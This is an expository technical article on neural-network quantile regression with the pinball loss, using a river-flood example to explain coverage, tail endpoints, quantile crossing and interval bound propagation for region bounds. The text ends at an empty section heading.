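# Quantile regression with the pinball loss in neural networks, and how far its bands can stand for the largest and smallest outcomes

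## Background: quantiles, coverage and the largest outcome

Quantile regression predicts a chosen quantile of an outcome from a set of inputs. The outcome falls at or below its 95% quantile with probability 0.95, and the median is the 50% quantile. Ordinary regression predicts an average, which doesn't show how far a single outcome may be from it. A neural network can perform quantile regression if it trains on the pinball loss, which penalizes errors on one side more than errors on the other. A low and a high predicted quantile form a band that should usually contain the outcome.

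*Quantile regression 40 years on* (Koenker, 2017) traces median regression, a special case of quantile regression, back to the eighteenth century. *Regression Quantiles* (Bassett and Koenker, 1978) extended it to every other quantile. Neural versions followed in the 1990s, and *A Quantile Regression Neural Network Approach to Estimating the Conditional Density* (2000) applied one to daily exchange rates, because risk managers in finance care most about the tails of the distribution.

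Many other people who want such a prediction also want it for the extremes. An engineer who designs a flood wall needs to know how high the water could get, and a factory that runs a robot arm beside its workers needs to know how far the arm could reach. Planning software has a similar need. *Bounding-Box Inference for Error-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, Shao and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that learn a model of their environment and simulate ahead with it. The farther apart the largest and smallest simulated results are, the more the agent should rely on real experience instead of the simulation. When the model's distribution has no bounds, a footnote in the paper suggests using a quantile slightly below 1 in place of the maximum and one slightly above 0 in place of the minimum. This substitution is convenient, but how much is lost by making it depends on several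 factors that are easy to confuse, and a small example helps to distinguish them.

### A river and its quantiles

Take a town on a river. Every evening a model receives the current height of the water and the rainfall upstream, and predicts the height at noon the next day. Even a perfect model could not reliably name the one correct number, since two evenings with identical readings can lead to different noons. What it could give is the conditional distribution: all the heights that can follow those readings, with their probabilities. Write Y for tomorrow's height and x for tonight's readings. The function

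F(y | x) = P(Y ≤ y | X = x)

is the probability that the water stays at or below y. The conditional quantile at quantile level τ is the smallest height that has at least probability τ at or below it:

q_τ(x) = inf { y : F(y | x) ≥ τ }.

Suppose, for simplicity, that one day in five brings a storm and the rest are dry, and that the evening readings are always enough to tell which is coming. After a dry reading, the river ends up between 1.0 and 1.4 metres, and after a storm reading, between 1.8 and 3.4 metres, with every height in the range equally likely. The conditional 95% quantile is then 1.38 metres on dry days and 3.32 metres on storm days.

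An exceedance is an observed outcome above the predicted high quantile. By definition, the water level exceeds a correct 95% quantile one time in twenty, or on about 18 days a year. Even a perfect model has exceedances at this rate, so they don't indicate a fault.

A band is the range between a low quantile and a high one. *Conformalized Quantile Regression* (Romano, Patterson and Candès, 2019) gives the standard recipe, which uses the predicted 5% and 95% quantiles for a band with a nominal level of 90%. The nominal level is the coverage the band should have. On storm days in the example, this band runs from 1.88 to 3.32 metres. One storm day in ten falls outside it, half of them above and half below.

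### Coverage on average and coverage where it counts

Coverage is the share of new outcomes that fall inside the band, or below the bound if there is only an upper one. Dewolf, De Baets and Waegeman (2021) point out in *Valid prediction intervals for regression problems* that a band spanning every possible value has perfect coverage but is useless, so they also judge bands by their average width.

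There is a less obvious problem. Suppose the town has a cruder model that uses no readings and must predict the same number every day. The water stays at or below 3.00 metres on 95% of all days, so the model will predict 3.00 metres if it has learned correctly.

| | Dry days | Storm days | All days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of days | 80% | 20% | 100% |
| Correct 95% quantile | 1.38 m | 3.32 m | 3.00 m |
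| Coverage of a fixed bound at 3.00 m | 100% | 75% | 95% |
| Highest possible water | 1.40 m | 3.40 m | 3.40 m |

The fixed bound has a marginal coverage, the average over all inputs, of exactly 95%. Its conditional coverage, the coverage at one given input, is 100% before a dry day and 75% before a storm. In a thousand days the water tops the bound 50 times, all on storm days. That total is correct for 95% coverage, so checking only the average would not reveal the problem.

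*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who tells each patient what range of blood-pressure change to expect. The ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25, as long as they were right for enough of the older patients.

A milder case of this occurs in real medical data. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, audited forecasts of Alzheimer's biomarkers whose bands had been widened or narrowed on held-out patients until marginal coverage was right. In one cohort, a nominal 90% band covered 33 of 40 visits (83%) by the most severely impaired patients. A correct band would do that badly about one time in ten by luck, so this figure alone is weak evidence. The pattern across groups is stronger evidence. Coverage fell short by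 6.1 percentage points on average in groups at high clinical risk, but was on target on average in groups defined by sex, age, education or race. Zhong and colleagues attribute this partly to the same cause as in the river table, which is that errors in the severe group have a heavier tail than errors in the whole population. A width that suits the population is therefore too narrow for that group, however many patients the calibration uses.

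Barber and colleagues explain why no useful method can guarantee conditional coverage without assuming something about the distribution. The distribution might change abruptly at exactly the input in question, and finite data cannot rule that out. When inputs vary continuously, a method that guarantees conditional coverage for every possible distribution must produce bands of infinite average width at almost every input. This problem does not arise for the river in the table only because the river has just two kinds of evening, and each recurs.

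Even a weaker requirement, 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of all cases, calls for wide bands. A crude way to meet it is to use a band with 99.5% marginal coverage. If every miss fell in one such group, the band would still miss at most 5% of that group's cases. Barber and colleagues prove that no method free of assumptions can produce essentially narrower bands on average. Any conditional guarantee therefore needs some assumption, usually that similar inputs lead to similar outcomes.

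### The largest possible outcome

The last row of the table is a different kind of quantity from the others. The upper endpoint at a given input is the smallest value that the outcome never exceeds, and the lower endpoint is the largest value that it never falls below. On storm days the upper endpoint is 3.40 metres, only 8 centimetres above the 95% quantile. The two are this close because the example makes all heights equally likely up to a sharp cut-off.

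Suppose instead that each further half metre of water is ten times less likely than the last, but never impossible. Then the upper endpoint is infinite, although every quantile below 100% is finite. The same is true of many standard distributions, including the bell curve. A robot arm is an easier case, because its length sets a finite endpoint that an engineer can get from the design.

A high quantile does not depend on how far the values above it extend. Koenker describes this property for the median, which stays the same when probability is moved around above it or around below it, and the same holds for every quantile. In the example, the top 5% of storm days lie between 3.32 and 3.40 metres. If they were spread out up to 6 metres, the 95% quantile would still be 3.32 metres. Koenker counts this as an advantage, and for most statistical purposes it is, since a single freak reading cannot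 distort the estimate much. It is a drawback for whoever is building the wall, because the quantile would not show that the water could reach 6 metres.

Flood engineers mostly avoid confusing quantiles with maximums by stating the probability. The "hundred-year flood" is a quantile, the height that the water has a 1% chance of exceeding in any one year, not the highest flood possible. Problems arise when a calculation treats a quantile as a maximum.

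### Three sources of error

Apart from the crude model, everything so far has been about correct quantiles. A trained network's quantiles are estimates and can be wrong. *Selective Dyna-Style Planning Under Limited Model Capacity* (Abbas, Sokota and colleagues, 2020) separates three reasons why a prediction may miss.

One source of error is randomness in the world, often called aleatoric uncertainty. Identical evenings can be followed by different outcomes at noon, and neither more records nor a bigger model will change that. A band is meant to describe this randomness. If it were the only source of error, a band between the correct quantiles would have its nominal coverage at every input.

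Another is too little data to determine the model's parameters well. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) gives the general rule that this uncertainty is lower where training points are dense. It is large for high quantiles, because they depend on rare outcomes. A thousand days of records contain about 200 storm days, of which about ten lie above the storm-day 95% quantile and about two above the 99% quantile. Dewolf and colleagues identify this scarcity of tail data as a weakness of quantile networks in particular. The resulting error can make the bands too narrow or too wide. In the experiments of Romano and colleagues, neural bands could fall substantially short of their nominal coverage, and occasionally they were wider than necessary.

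Model inadequacy is the error that remains in the best model of a given class however much data it receives, so only a richer model can remove it. The crude river model is a pure example. Even with a million years of records, it would still predict 3.00 metres, which is 1.62 metres too high on dry days and 0.32 metres too low before a storm.

Model inadequacy can inflate a model's estimate of noise. Abbas and colleagues observe that a straight-line model treats the curve x + sin(x), which contains no randomness, as a line plus noise. If the model also estimates the size of the noise, it will include the error from fitting a straight line to a curve. *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (2025) describes this effect as a defect because it overstates how random the world is. Planning methods try to exploit the effect, since the inflated estimate is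 useful to an agent that only needs to identify where its model is unreliable.

Abbas and colleagues tested this by training networks on 5,000 points from a wavier curve, again without any randomness. The networks were too small to follow the curve, and their noise estimate rose where their predictions were wrong. Disagreement among several trained networks, the usual check for too little data, did not reliably reveal those errors, because models of the same limited class can agree on the same wrong answer. The test shows that a noise estimate can signal this kind of error, but it used one artificial curve and estimated a variance, which leaves open how well a pair of quantiles would do the same.

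Whether variation counts as randomness or as a model's inadequacy also depends on the model. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) gives the example of a die roll, which is random for any model that does not track the die's motion and predictable in principle for one that does. Likewise, if a dam upstream releases water on a schedule, a model without the schedule must treat the releases as chance, and its correct 95% quantile will be higher on days without a release than that of a model with the schedule. A conditional quantile is always relative to the model's inputs. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) describes two schools of thought on what to call the part of the uncertainty that a better model could remove, but the remedy does not depend on the name.

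Haußmann and colleagues add the case in which the world changes after training. If the town upstream builds a levee, the old records no longer describe how the river behaves. Most methods for estimating uncertainty are calibrated only for new cases from the same distribution as the old ones, so the band on the first storm day after the levee may be just as narrow as before.

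## The pinball loss and the networks trained on it

The distribution in the river example was known, so its quantiles could be calculated. A network is trained only on records, each pairing an evening's readings with the next day's water level. No record contains the 95% quantile, so training cannot compare the network's output with it. Training therefore needs a loss that scores each prediction against the outcome that followed, and whose average is lowest when the prediction is the quantile.

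The pinball loss has this property. For an outcome y, a prediction ŷ and a quantile level τ, it is

ℓ_τ(y, ŷ) = τ · (y − ŷ) if y ≥ ŷ,

ℓ_τ(y, ŷ) = (1 − τ) · (ŷ − y) if y < ŷ.

The pinball loss weights each unit of error by τ when the prediction is too low and by 1 − τ when it is too high. At τ = 0.5 the weights are equal and the loss is half the absolute error. *Probabilistic Neural Networks (PNNs) with t-Distributed Outputs* (Pourkamali-Anaraki, 2025) works through the example of τ = 0.95, where the weights are 0.95 and 0.05. Predicting one metre too low then adds as much to the loss as predicting 19 metres too high, so minimizing the loss pushes the prediction upward until most outcomes lie below it.

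### Why the loss is smallest at the quantile

Suppose the model predicts 3.00 metres on every storm evening, and consider raising that prediction by one centimetre. On the 75% of storm days when the river ends up lower, the loss grows by 0.05 centimetres. On the other 25% it shrinks by 0.95 centimetres. The average change is 0.75 × 0.05 − 0.25 × 0.95 = −0.20 centimetres, so the higher prediction is better. The same sum for any prediction gives the slope of the expected loss:

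slope at ŷ = (1 − τ) · F(ŷ) − τ · (1 − F(ŷ)) = F(ŷ) − τ,

where F(ŷ) is the probability that the outcome is at or below ŷ. Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz (2018), in *Single-Model Uncertainties for Deep Learning*, get the same result by writing the expected loss as two integrals and differentiating. Since F never decreases, the slope is negative below the quantile, zero at it and positive above it. The expected loss is therefore smallest at the τ-quantile. On storm days the slope reaches zero at 3.32 metres, where F is 0.95.

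The slope depends only on the shares of outcomes above and below the prediction, not on their distances from it. For example, if the outcomes are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 and the quantile level is 0.7, a prediction of 3 is too low for the 4 and the 10, by 1 and 7. This adds 0.7 × 8 = 5.6 to the loss. The prediction is too high for the 1 and the 2, by 2 and 1, which adds 0.3 × 3 = 0.9. The total loss is 6.5. The table shows the total loss for other predictions, and again with the largest outcome changed to 100.

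| Prediction | Total loss with 1, 2, 3, 4, 10 | Total loss with 1, 2, 3, 4, 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10.5 | 73.5 |
| 2 | 8.0 | 71.0 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 69.5 |
| **4** | **6.0** | **69.0** |
| 10 | 9.0 | 72.0 |

The prediction 4 has the lowest loss in both columns. Moving the outlier adds 63 to the loss in every row, because no prediction in the table lies above it in either case, so the same row stays lowest. The mean, which squared error would select, jumps from 4 to 22. The size of an exceedance changes the value of the loss but not where its minimum lies, so a network trained with this loss learns how often the water rises above its prediction but nothing about how high it then goes.

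Some losses other than rescaled versions of the pinball loss also have their minimum at the quantile, although *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting* (2026) describes the pinball loss as the only one, up to rescaling. If all outcomes are positive, for example, the pinball loss on their logarithms has its minimum at the same quantile, because an increasing function maps the 95% quantile on one scale to the 95% quantile on the other. Forecasters rely on this property of increasing functions. The model in *Revisiting the Generic Transformer* (2026) predicts quantiles on a compressed scale and converts them back with the hyperbolic sine, which is an increasing function. A predicted mean would generally be wrong after the same conversion.

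### Training with two outputs

Training adjusts the network's weights a little at a time, in the direction that lowers the loss on a small batch of examples. For one example, the derivative of the loss with respect to the prediction takes one of two values:

- −τ if the outcome lies above the prediction, which pushes the prediction up;
- 1 − τ if it lies below, which pushes the prediction down.

The standard algorithm multiplies the derivative of the pinball loss with respect to the network's output by the sensitivity of that output to each weight, and changes the weights accordingly. At τ = 0.95, an outcome above the output pushes it up 19 times as hard as an outcome below pushes it down, so the pushes balance when one outcome in twenty is above the output.

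The usual network for predicting a band has one output unit for each end, and the two units share all the earlier layers. For a 90% band, one unit uses the loss at τ = 0.05 and the other at τ = 0.95, and training minimizes the sum of the two losses. Grillo, Han and Werpachowska (2023), in *Prediction interval for neural network models using weighted asymmetric loss functions*, added a third unit for the median and used the network to forecast the daily sales of 15 food products and the revenue of ten food stores. They also trained a separate network of the same size for each level. Separate training brought the coverage closer to nominal, probably because no layer had to serve all three quantiles, but it took more computing and sometimes put the quantiles in the wrong order.

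### How rarely a high quantile gets a push upward

At τ = 0.95, the balance between the upward and downward gradients depends on rare outcomes above the prediction. If the prediction is correct, a batch of four examples contains no such outcome with probability 0.95⁴, or 81%. The table gives this probability for other batch sizes and levels.

| Quantile level | Batch of 4 | Batch of 32 | Batch of 128 |
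| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 81% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 0.99 | 96% | 72% | 28% |
| 0.999 | 99.6% | 97% | 88% |

Training with batches of four lowers the high quantile slightly in about four steps out of five and raises it sharply in the others, when the batch contains an outcome above the quantile. These changes average out correctly over many batches, so small batches by themselves make the learned quantile noisy but not systematically too low or too high.

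The noise matters because the signal is weak. Suppose the prediction is a little too low, so that 6% of outcomes exceed it where 5% should. The average upward push per example is then 0.01, with a standard deviation of about 0.24 across examples. The random error in the average stays larger than 0.01 until more than 500 examples are included.

Larger batches help with this, but they don't add exceedances that aren't in the data. In *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) trained quantile networks with batches of 128 on seven engineering datasets. One of them, on the drag of yacht hulls, left only 154 training rows in some runs. About four of those rows lie above a correct 97.5% quantile, and the network has to learn from them how that quantile depends on six inputs.

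### Many quantiles at once

A network with K output units can learn K quantiles, and its training loss is the sum or average of the K pinball losses. Together, the quantiles describe the whole distribution without assuming that it follows a bell curve or any other named shape. Their average also estimates the mean, because the average of a distribution's quantiles over all levels equals its mean. *Revisiting Tabular Deep Regression* (2026) describes this average as the typical way to get a single prediction from such a network.

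The design is now common in forecasting. A time-series foundation model is a large network trained on very many series, which can forecast a new one without further training. *Toto 2.0* (2026) reports that quantile outputs have become standard in the leading models of this type. The previous Toto model predicted the parameters of a mixture of bell-like distributions with heavy tails, and its training became numerically unstable as the model grew. Moirai 2.0, another foundation model, also moved from a mixture distribution to quantiles, according to *Beyond Accuracy* (2025). *Time Flies When You Parallelise* (2026) presents a newer family of forecasters, again with nine quantile outputs and the average pinball loss.

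Toto 2.0 and Moirai 2.0 predict nine quantiles, at levels from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. The widest band they predict directly runs from the 0.1 to the 0.9 quantile, so its nominal level is 80% and one outcome in five should fall outside it. A user who wants an estimate close to the largest outcome has to get it another way.

Models for tables of data predict quantiles further into the tails. In *TabICLv2*, Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) pretrained a network on about 35 million artificial tables. Given a new table with some known outcomes, the network predicts 999 quantiles for each missing outcome, at levels from 0.001 to 0.999, without any change to its weights. Beyond the outermost levels, the software extends the distribution with an exponential curve, an assumption that training with the pinball loss did not test. An exponential tail has no upper endpoint, so for the storm days,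 whose water never exceeds 3.40 metres, it would give some probability to every height above that.

A competing design divides the range of outcomes into bins and predicts a probability for each. *TabPFN-3* (2026) uses this design and ranked first in its own comparison on pinball loss at levels from 0.1 to 0.9, ahead of the model by Qu and colleagues. In their own early tests, however, Qu and colleagues had found that quantile outputs gave better single predictions than bins. The two results don't settle which output is better. The first compares whole models, which differ in much more than their outputs, the second evaluated the mean, and neither tested the tails.

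### Networks that take the quantile level as an input

A network with a fixed set of output units predicts only the quantile levels chosen before training. An implicit quantile network takes the level τ as an additional input, so one output can return any quantile. Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* for an agent that plays Atari video games. For each possible move, the network predicts quantiles of the total future reward, which varies from one game to the next.

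The network works in four steps:

1. It turns the game screen into a list of numbers, as an ordinary network for this task does.
2. It draws a random τ between 0 and 1 and computes 64 cosines of it, cos(πiτ) for i from 0 to 63. A small layer turns these into a second list of the same length as the first.
3. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry, so that τ affects every feature of the screen.
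4. The final layers produce the predicted quantile, and the pinball loss at that same τ scores it.

Over 57 games, the median score was 218% of a human reference player's, against 193% for an earlier agent with a fixed set of quantiles. *Quantile Q-Learning* (2025) lists several later agents based on these two, including versions that guarantee the correct order of the quantiles. The game scores measure how well the agents play, and the agents chose moves by average predicted reward, so the scores are weak evidence of how accurate the extreme quantiles are.

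Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz applied the idea to ordinary regression and called it simultaneous quantile regression. They draw a new τ for each training example. After training, you get a band by running the network twice on the same input, for instance with τ = 0.025 and τ = 0.975.

Drawing levels at random leaves even fewer examples to train the tail. Only one draw in twenty lands above 0.95, and for a correct network the outcome exceeds the prediction with probability 1 − τ, which averages 0.025 over that range. So only one example in 800 pushes up the prediction for some level above 0.95, compared with one example in 20 for a dedicated output at 0.95. The implicit network's prediction at τ = 0.99 therefore depends heavily on what it has learned at lower levels and on the smoothness of the cosines. That can help if the distribution has a regular shape, but the network also returns a plausible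 number for an extreme level whether or not the data contain any evidence about it.

### Quantiles in the wrong order

The true 95% quantile can never be lower than the true 5% quantile, but the basic loss scores each output separately, so a network may predict 2.10 metres for the 5% quantile and 2.00 metres for the 95% quantile. This is called quantile crossing. It mostly happens where the true band is narrow or the data are thin, because small errors are then enough to reverse the order.

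Sorting the outputs after training is the simplest remedy. *Toto 2.0* does it, as does the model by Qu and colleagues by default. Hatalis, Lamadrid and colleagues (2019), in *A Novel Smoothed Loss and Penalty Function for Noncrossing Composite Quantile Estimation*, object that sorting lacks a strong theoretical foundation and may give inappropriate quantiles. But sorting always lowers the total pinball loss when predictions are out of order. The pinball loss equals τ · (y − ŷ) plus the amount, if any, by which ŷ exceeds y. If two predictions a > b are in the wrong order for the levels τ₁ < τ₂, swapping them leaves the second part of the total unchanged and lowers the first part by (τ₂ − τ₁) · (a − b). In the example, the reduction is 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.09 metres, whatever the water level is the next day.

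Sorting doesn't guarantee a good band. The example band runs from 2.00 to 2.10 metres after sorting and looks like a very confident forecast, although it comes from two inconsistent outputs. Software that sorts without recording the crossings discards a useful warning.

Other remedies act during training. *CLEAR* (2025) penalizes crossing by adding to the loss any amount by which the low quantile exceeds the median and any amount by which the median exceeds the high quantile. *Estimation of temperature and precipitation uncertainties using quantile neural networks* (2026) uses a similar term for weather data, and lists crossing and small samples as possible reasons why geoscientists have made little use of these networks. Such penalties act only at the training inputs, so crossing can still occur elsewhere.

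Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz found in a test on artificial data that learning all quantile levels in one network greatly reduced crossing, even without a penalty for it. Guaranteeing that quantiles never cross requires a suitable architecture. Nareklishvili, Polson and Sokolov (2025), in *Generative Quantile Bayesian Prediction*, mention networks that are monotone by construction. One simple version predicts the low quantile and a non-negative gap, then adds them to get the high quantile.

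### Smoothing the kink

The pinball loss has a sharp corner where the prediction equals the outcome. Its derivative jumps there from one value to another and doesn't shrink as the prediction gets close, so training can keep jittering around the minimum. Some methods round off the corner.

Dabney and colleagues replace the straight lines near zero with a parabola. Within a distance κ of the outcome, the push is proportional to the error, and beyond κ it is the usual τ or 1 − τ. This shifts the minimum. For small κ, the prediction moves towards the median by about (τ − ½) · κ, whatever the distribution. In the example with five outcomes, κ = 1 moves the best prediction from 4 to 3.8. On storm days, κ = 10 centimetres lowers the 95% quantile from 3.32 to 3.275 metres, which raises the rate of exceedances from 5% to 7.8%. The low quantile moves up by the same amount, so the smoothing makes bands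 too narrow. With a very large κ, the prediction becomes an expectile, the counterpart of a quantile for squared errors.

Hatalis and colleagues, who forecast the output of wind farms, smooth the corner with a logistic curve. The usual form replaces the loss on an error u = y − ŷ with τu + s · log(1 + exp(−u/s)), where s sets the amount of rounding. Differentiating shows that the minimum is the τ-quantile of the sum of the outcome and a small random disturbance of scale s. Extra randomness spreads a distribution out, so the high quantile usually ends up slightly too high and the low one slightly too low. This widens the band, whereas the other method narrows it, although the two look alike on a graph. Both errors are small if the rounding is much smaller than the width of the band.

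### What widens a band and what doesn't

Randomness in the outcomes widens the band, as intended. If identical evenings lead to different water levels, the upward and downward pushes from the loss balance at a different height for each of the two outputs, so the outputs settle apart.

A model's inability to fit the data also widens the band. Almost every network adds an adjustable constant to its output, and changing that constant moves the prediction at every input in the same direction. Grillo and colleagues show that, as a result, the share of outcomes below the prediction, averaged over all inputs, equals τ at the minimum of the expected loss. This holds for networks of any size. If a network is too small to follow the data, its errors contribute to the distances between prediction and outcome, and the high output must rise until only 5% of outcomes lie above it.

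Suppose that x is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, and that the outcome is exactly x², with no randomness. The best linear model predicts a flat line at each level, at 0.9025 for the 95% quantile and 0.0025 for the 5% quantile. The resulting band has the correct average coverage of 90%, but its width is 0.9, while a perfect model's band would have a width of zero. The outcome always falls above the band where x is within 0.05 of either end, and below it where x is within 0.05 of 0.

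*Local Conformal Predictions for Calibrated Surrogates* (2026) trains networks to replace a calculation of physical quantities called amplitudes. Each input has one true amplitude, so the predicted quantiles mostly describe the network's own error.

Each further weight adds a balance condition, in which inputs count more where that weight has more effect on the prediction. Grillo and colleagues argue heuristically, assuming unlimited data, that a large enough network must therefore have the correct share of outcomes below its prediction at every input. A network of moderate size can have a wider band in the regions it fits badly. How precisely the width singles out those regions depends on the network, and the theory doesn't cover this.

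With limited data, a flexible network can make the band too narrow. Most inputs occur only once in the records, so in the extreme case of overfitting, the network passes through every recorded outcome. It then has zero loss at every quantile level, and its high and low outputs are equal, so the band has zero width. The usual protection is to stop training when the loss on held-out data stops improving, as Lawal and colleagues do. If this only partly prevents overfitting, the band is still too narrow.

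Missing data are the hardest case, because they don't affect the band in any consistent direction. The loss is a sum over training examples, and no term in it covers inputs that never occurred. Lawal and colleagues point out that a network built from rectified linear units, which pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero, continues in straight lines far from its data, with a separate slope for each output. If the high quantile rises by 2 centimetres per millimetre of rain at the edge of the records and the low quantile by 3, the band shrinks as the rain gets heavier, and eventually the quantiles cross. If the slopes are swapped, the band grows without limit. Which of the two happens depends on the fit inside the recorded range, not on how little we know about the rain outside it.

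Researchers who use quantile networks generally treat them as a measure of randomness alone. *Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling* (2026), which predicts how materials respond to loads, says that its bands leave out uncertainty about the model. Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz pair their quantile network with a separate detector for unfamiliar inputs. The detector is a set of simple functions trained to return zero on all the training data, so a value far from zero signals an input unlike that data. They also set model inadequacy aside, arguing that deep networks can approximate any function. That assumption is reasonable for a large network with a fixed task but poor for a small model of a complicated environment, where the errors that a planning agent has to detect come largely from the model's limits.

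The detector was a precaution. Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz did not test whether the bands themselves widen on unfamiliar inputs, but the benchmark by Lawal and colleagues did. In its hardest setting, networks trained on one range of conditions had to predict in another, such as concrete older than any in the training data, or a power plant during hotter hours than any in the training data. On five of the seven datasets the new inputs lay entirely outside the old range, and on the other two the relation between inputs and outcome had changed. The network had three outputs, for the median and the two ends of a 95% band.

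On average over the seven datasets, the typical error of the network's central prediction rose from 5% of the outcome's full range to 39% in the new conditions. The band's average width there was 27% of the range, less than the typical error, and coverage fell from 90% to 46%.

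## From a band at one input to a bound over a region of inputs

So far the network has received exact inputs, but inputs can be uncertain too. If the rain gauge upstream breaks, the town knows only that the rainfall was somewhere between nothing and a heavy storm. Even with a working gauge, a forecast for two days ahead has the same problem, because the model needs tomorrow's water level as an input and has only a band for it. A planning agent that simulates several steps ahead has this problem at every step after the first.

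When each input has its own lower and upper limit, the possible inputs form a box. A region bound is one upper and one lower value meant to hold for every input in the box B:

U(B) = the largest value of q̂_0.95(x) for x in B,

L(B) = the smallest value of q̂_0.05(x) for x in B.

The hat marks the network's estimate of a quantile. L(B) and U(B) can come from different inputs. With correct quantiles and a broken gauge, L(B) is 1.02 metres, the 5% quantile before a dry day, and U(B) is 3.32 metres, the 95% quantile before a storm. The region band is 2.30 metres wide, although the band for any single evening is at most 1.44 metres wide.

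### What the network can output and what can happen

Suppose a network predicts only the average water level, 1.2 metres before a dry day and 2.6 metres before a storm. With the gauge broken, its output stays between those two values, but the water can be as low as 1.0 metre or as high as 3.4. Talvitie and colleagues use "output bound" for limits on the network's output over a box of inputs, and "outcome bound" for limits on what can happen in the world.

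When the box shrinks to a single input, the output bound has zero width because the network gives one number for that input, but the outcome still varies. A planner needs an outcome bound for the next state of its environment. For a function that the agent itself has learned, such as its estimate of the future reward from a state, an output bound is enough because the output is the quantity of interest.

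When a network outputs quantiles, a bound on its outputs is also an approximate bound on the outcome. The high output estimates a level that the water rarely exceeds at one input, so its largest value over the box estimates a level that the water rarely exceeds at any input in the box. Talvitie and colleagues suggest using the 0.95 and 0.05 quantiles in this way for neural networks. Any errors in the quantiles carry over to the bound, and calculating U(B) and L(B) inexactly adds another error.

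### Interval arithmetic, layer by layer

Finding the exact largest output of a network over a box is hard, but finding a value that is certainly high enough is easy. Interval arithmetic, which the literature on neural networks mostly calls interval bound propagation, passes lower and upper limits through the network:

1. Start with the limits on each input.
2. For the upper limit of a unit's weighted sum, multiply each positive weight by the upper limit of its input and each negative weight by the lower limit, then add the unit's constant. For the lower limit, swap the two.
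3. Apply the activation function to both limits. ReLU, the rectified linear function, never decreases, so the upper limit of the sum gives the upper limit of the unit's output. The same works for any other increasing function.
4. Repeat for each layer. At the end, keep the upper limit of the high-quantile output and the lower limit of the low-quantile output.

For example, a unit that computes 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 1, with both inputs between 0 and 1, has an upper limit of 2 · 1 − 3 · 0 + 1 = 3 and a lower limit of 2 · 0 − 3 · 1 + 1 = −2. After ReLU the limits are 0 and 3, and the next layer uses these as its input limits.

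Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, write the calculation more compactly. If c holds the midpoints of the limits and r their half-widths, a layer with weights W and constants b turns them into midpoints Wc + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| is W without its minus signs. A full pass therefore takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

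No step discards a value that the network could reach, so the final limits contain every possible output. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, state this formally for ReLU networks. All the errors of interval arithmetic therefore go one way: U(B) may come out too high and L(B) too low, never the reverse. (Strictly, this also requires control over the computer's rounding errors, which ordinary neural network software doesn't provide.)

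### Why the limits come out too wide

For a single unit with independent inputs the limits are exact, because all the inputs can reach the required extremes at once. The trouble starts when two units depend on the same input. The function 1 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) always equals 1. For x between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic gives this:

| Quantity | True range | Interval arithmetic |
| --- | --- | --- |
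| First ReLU(x) | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Second ReLU(x) | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 1 + first − second | always 1 | 0 to 2 |

The function could reach 2 only if x were 1 in the first unit and 0 in the second. If this function were the high-quantile output in metres, the region bound would be one metre too high. A trained network is unlikely to contain an exact duplicate, but it can have many units that respond to the same inputs and partly cancel.

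Mao and colleagues show how this affects a network with several layers. For two layers with weights W₁ and W₂ and no activation functions, the true half-width of the output is |W₂W₁|r, but interval arithmetic gives |W₂||W₁|r. It takes absolute values of the weights before multiplying them, so terms with opposite signs add up when they should cancel. Each further layer repeats this error on limits that are already too wide.

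Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues (2024), in *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again*, calculate the growth for layers that each apply a random rotation or reflection. With n units per layer, the true range of each output is about √(2n/π) times as wide as the input range, however many layers there are, because a chain of rotations and reflections is equivalent to a single one. Interval arithmetic widens the computed range by that factor at every layer. With 64 units the factor is 6.4, so after three layers the true range is 6.4 times as wide as at the start, and the computed range is 260 times as wide.

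These figures don't carry over directly to real networks, which have activation functions and trained weights, but Mao and colleagues report that the trend does. They also tested ReLU networks and found that training without interval arithmetic barely reduced the looseness.

A smaller box reduces the absolute error but not the relative error. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) describes how, as the box shrinks, the ratio of computed to true change approaches a constant set by the network's weights. For example, the function 1 + 2 · ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) has a true slope of 1 for positive x, but interval arithmetic adds 2 and 1 to get 3, so its bounds are three times as far apart as the true ones at any box width.

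Interval arithmetic may overestimate uncertainty even in a network with a single hidden layer. Talvitie and colleagues compared the uncertainty estimates from quantile networks with one hidden layer of 64 units against those from a hand-coded model. The networks frequently overestimated the uncertainty, while regression trees under a similar procedure did not. Talvitie and colleagues suspect that interval arithmetic caused the difference. That is plausible, but the trees also stored observed extremes instead of learned quantiles, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

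How loose the bounds from interval arithmetic are depends on the particular network, not on the function it computes. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (2019) proves that for any continuous function on a bounded region there is a ReLU network that approximates it closely and on which interval arithmetic is almost exact. Mirman and colleagues prove that no ReLU network can classify even three points on a line so that interval arithmetic confirms every correct region. The two results are compatible because the first allows a small error, while the second requires the proof to work right up to the point where the label changes. An error of a millimetre in a region bound is harmless, so a suitable quantile network should exist, but there is no reason to expect training on the pinball loss alone to find it.

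Certified training looks for such networks by including the interval limits in the loss. Mao and colleagues found that this makes the limits nearly exact but reduces accuracy, because it strongly restricts the weights. For a quantile network, the tighter limits could therefore come with wider bands, since bands tend to widen when a model fits worse.

### Tighter limits and what they cost

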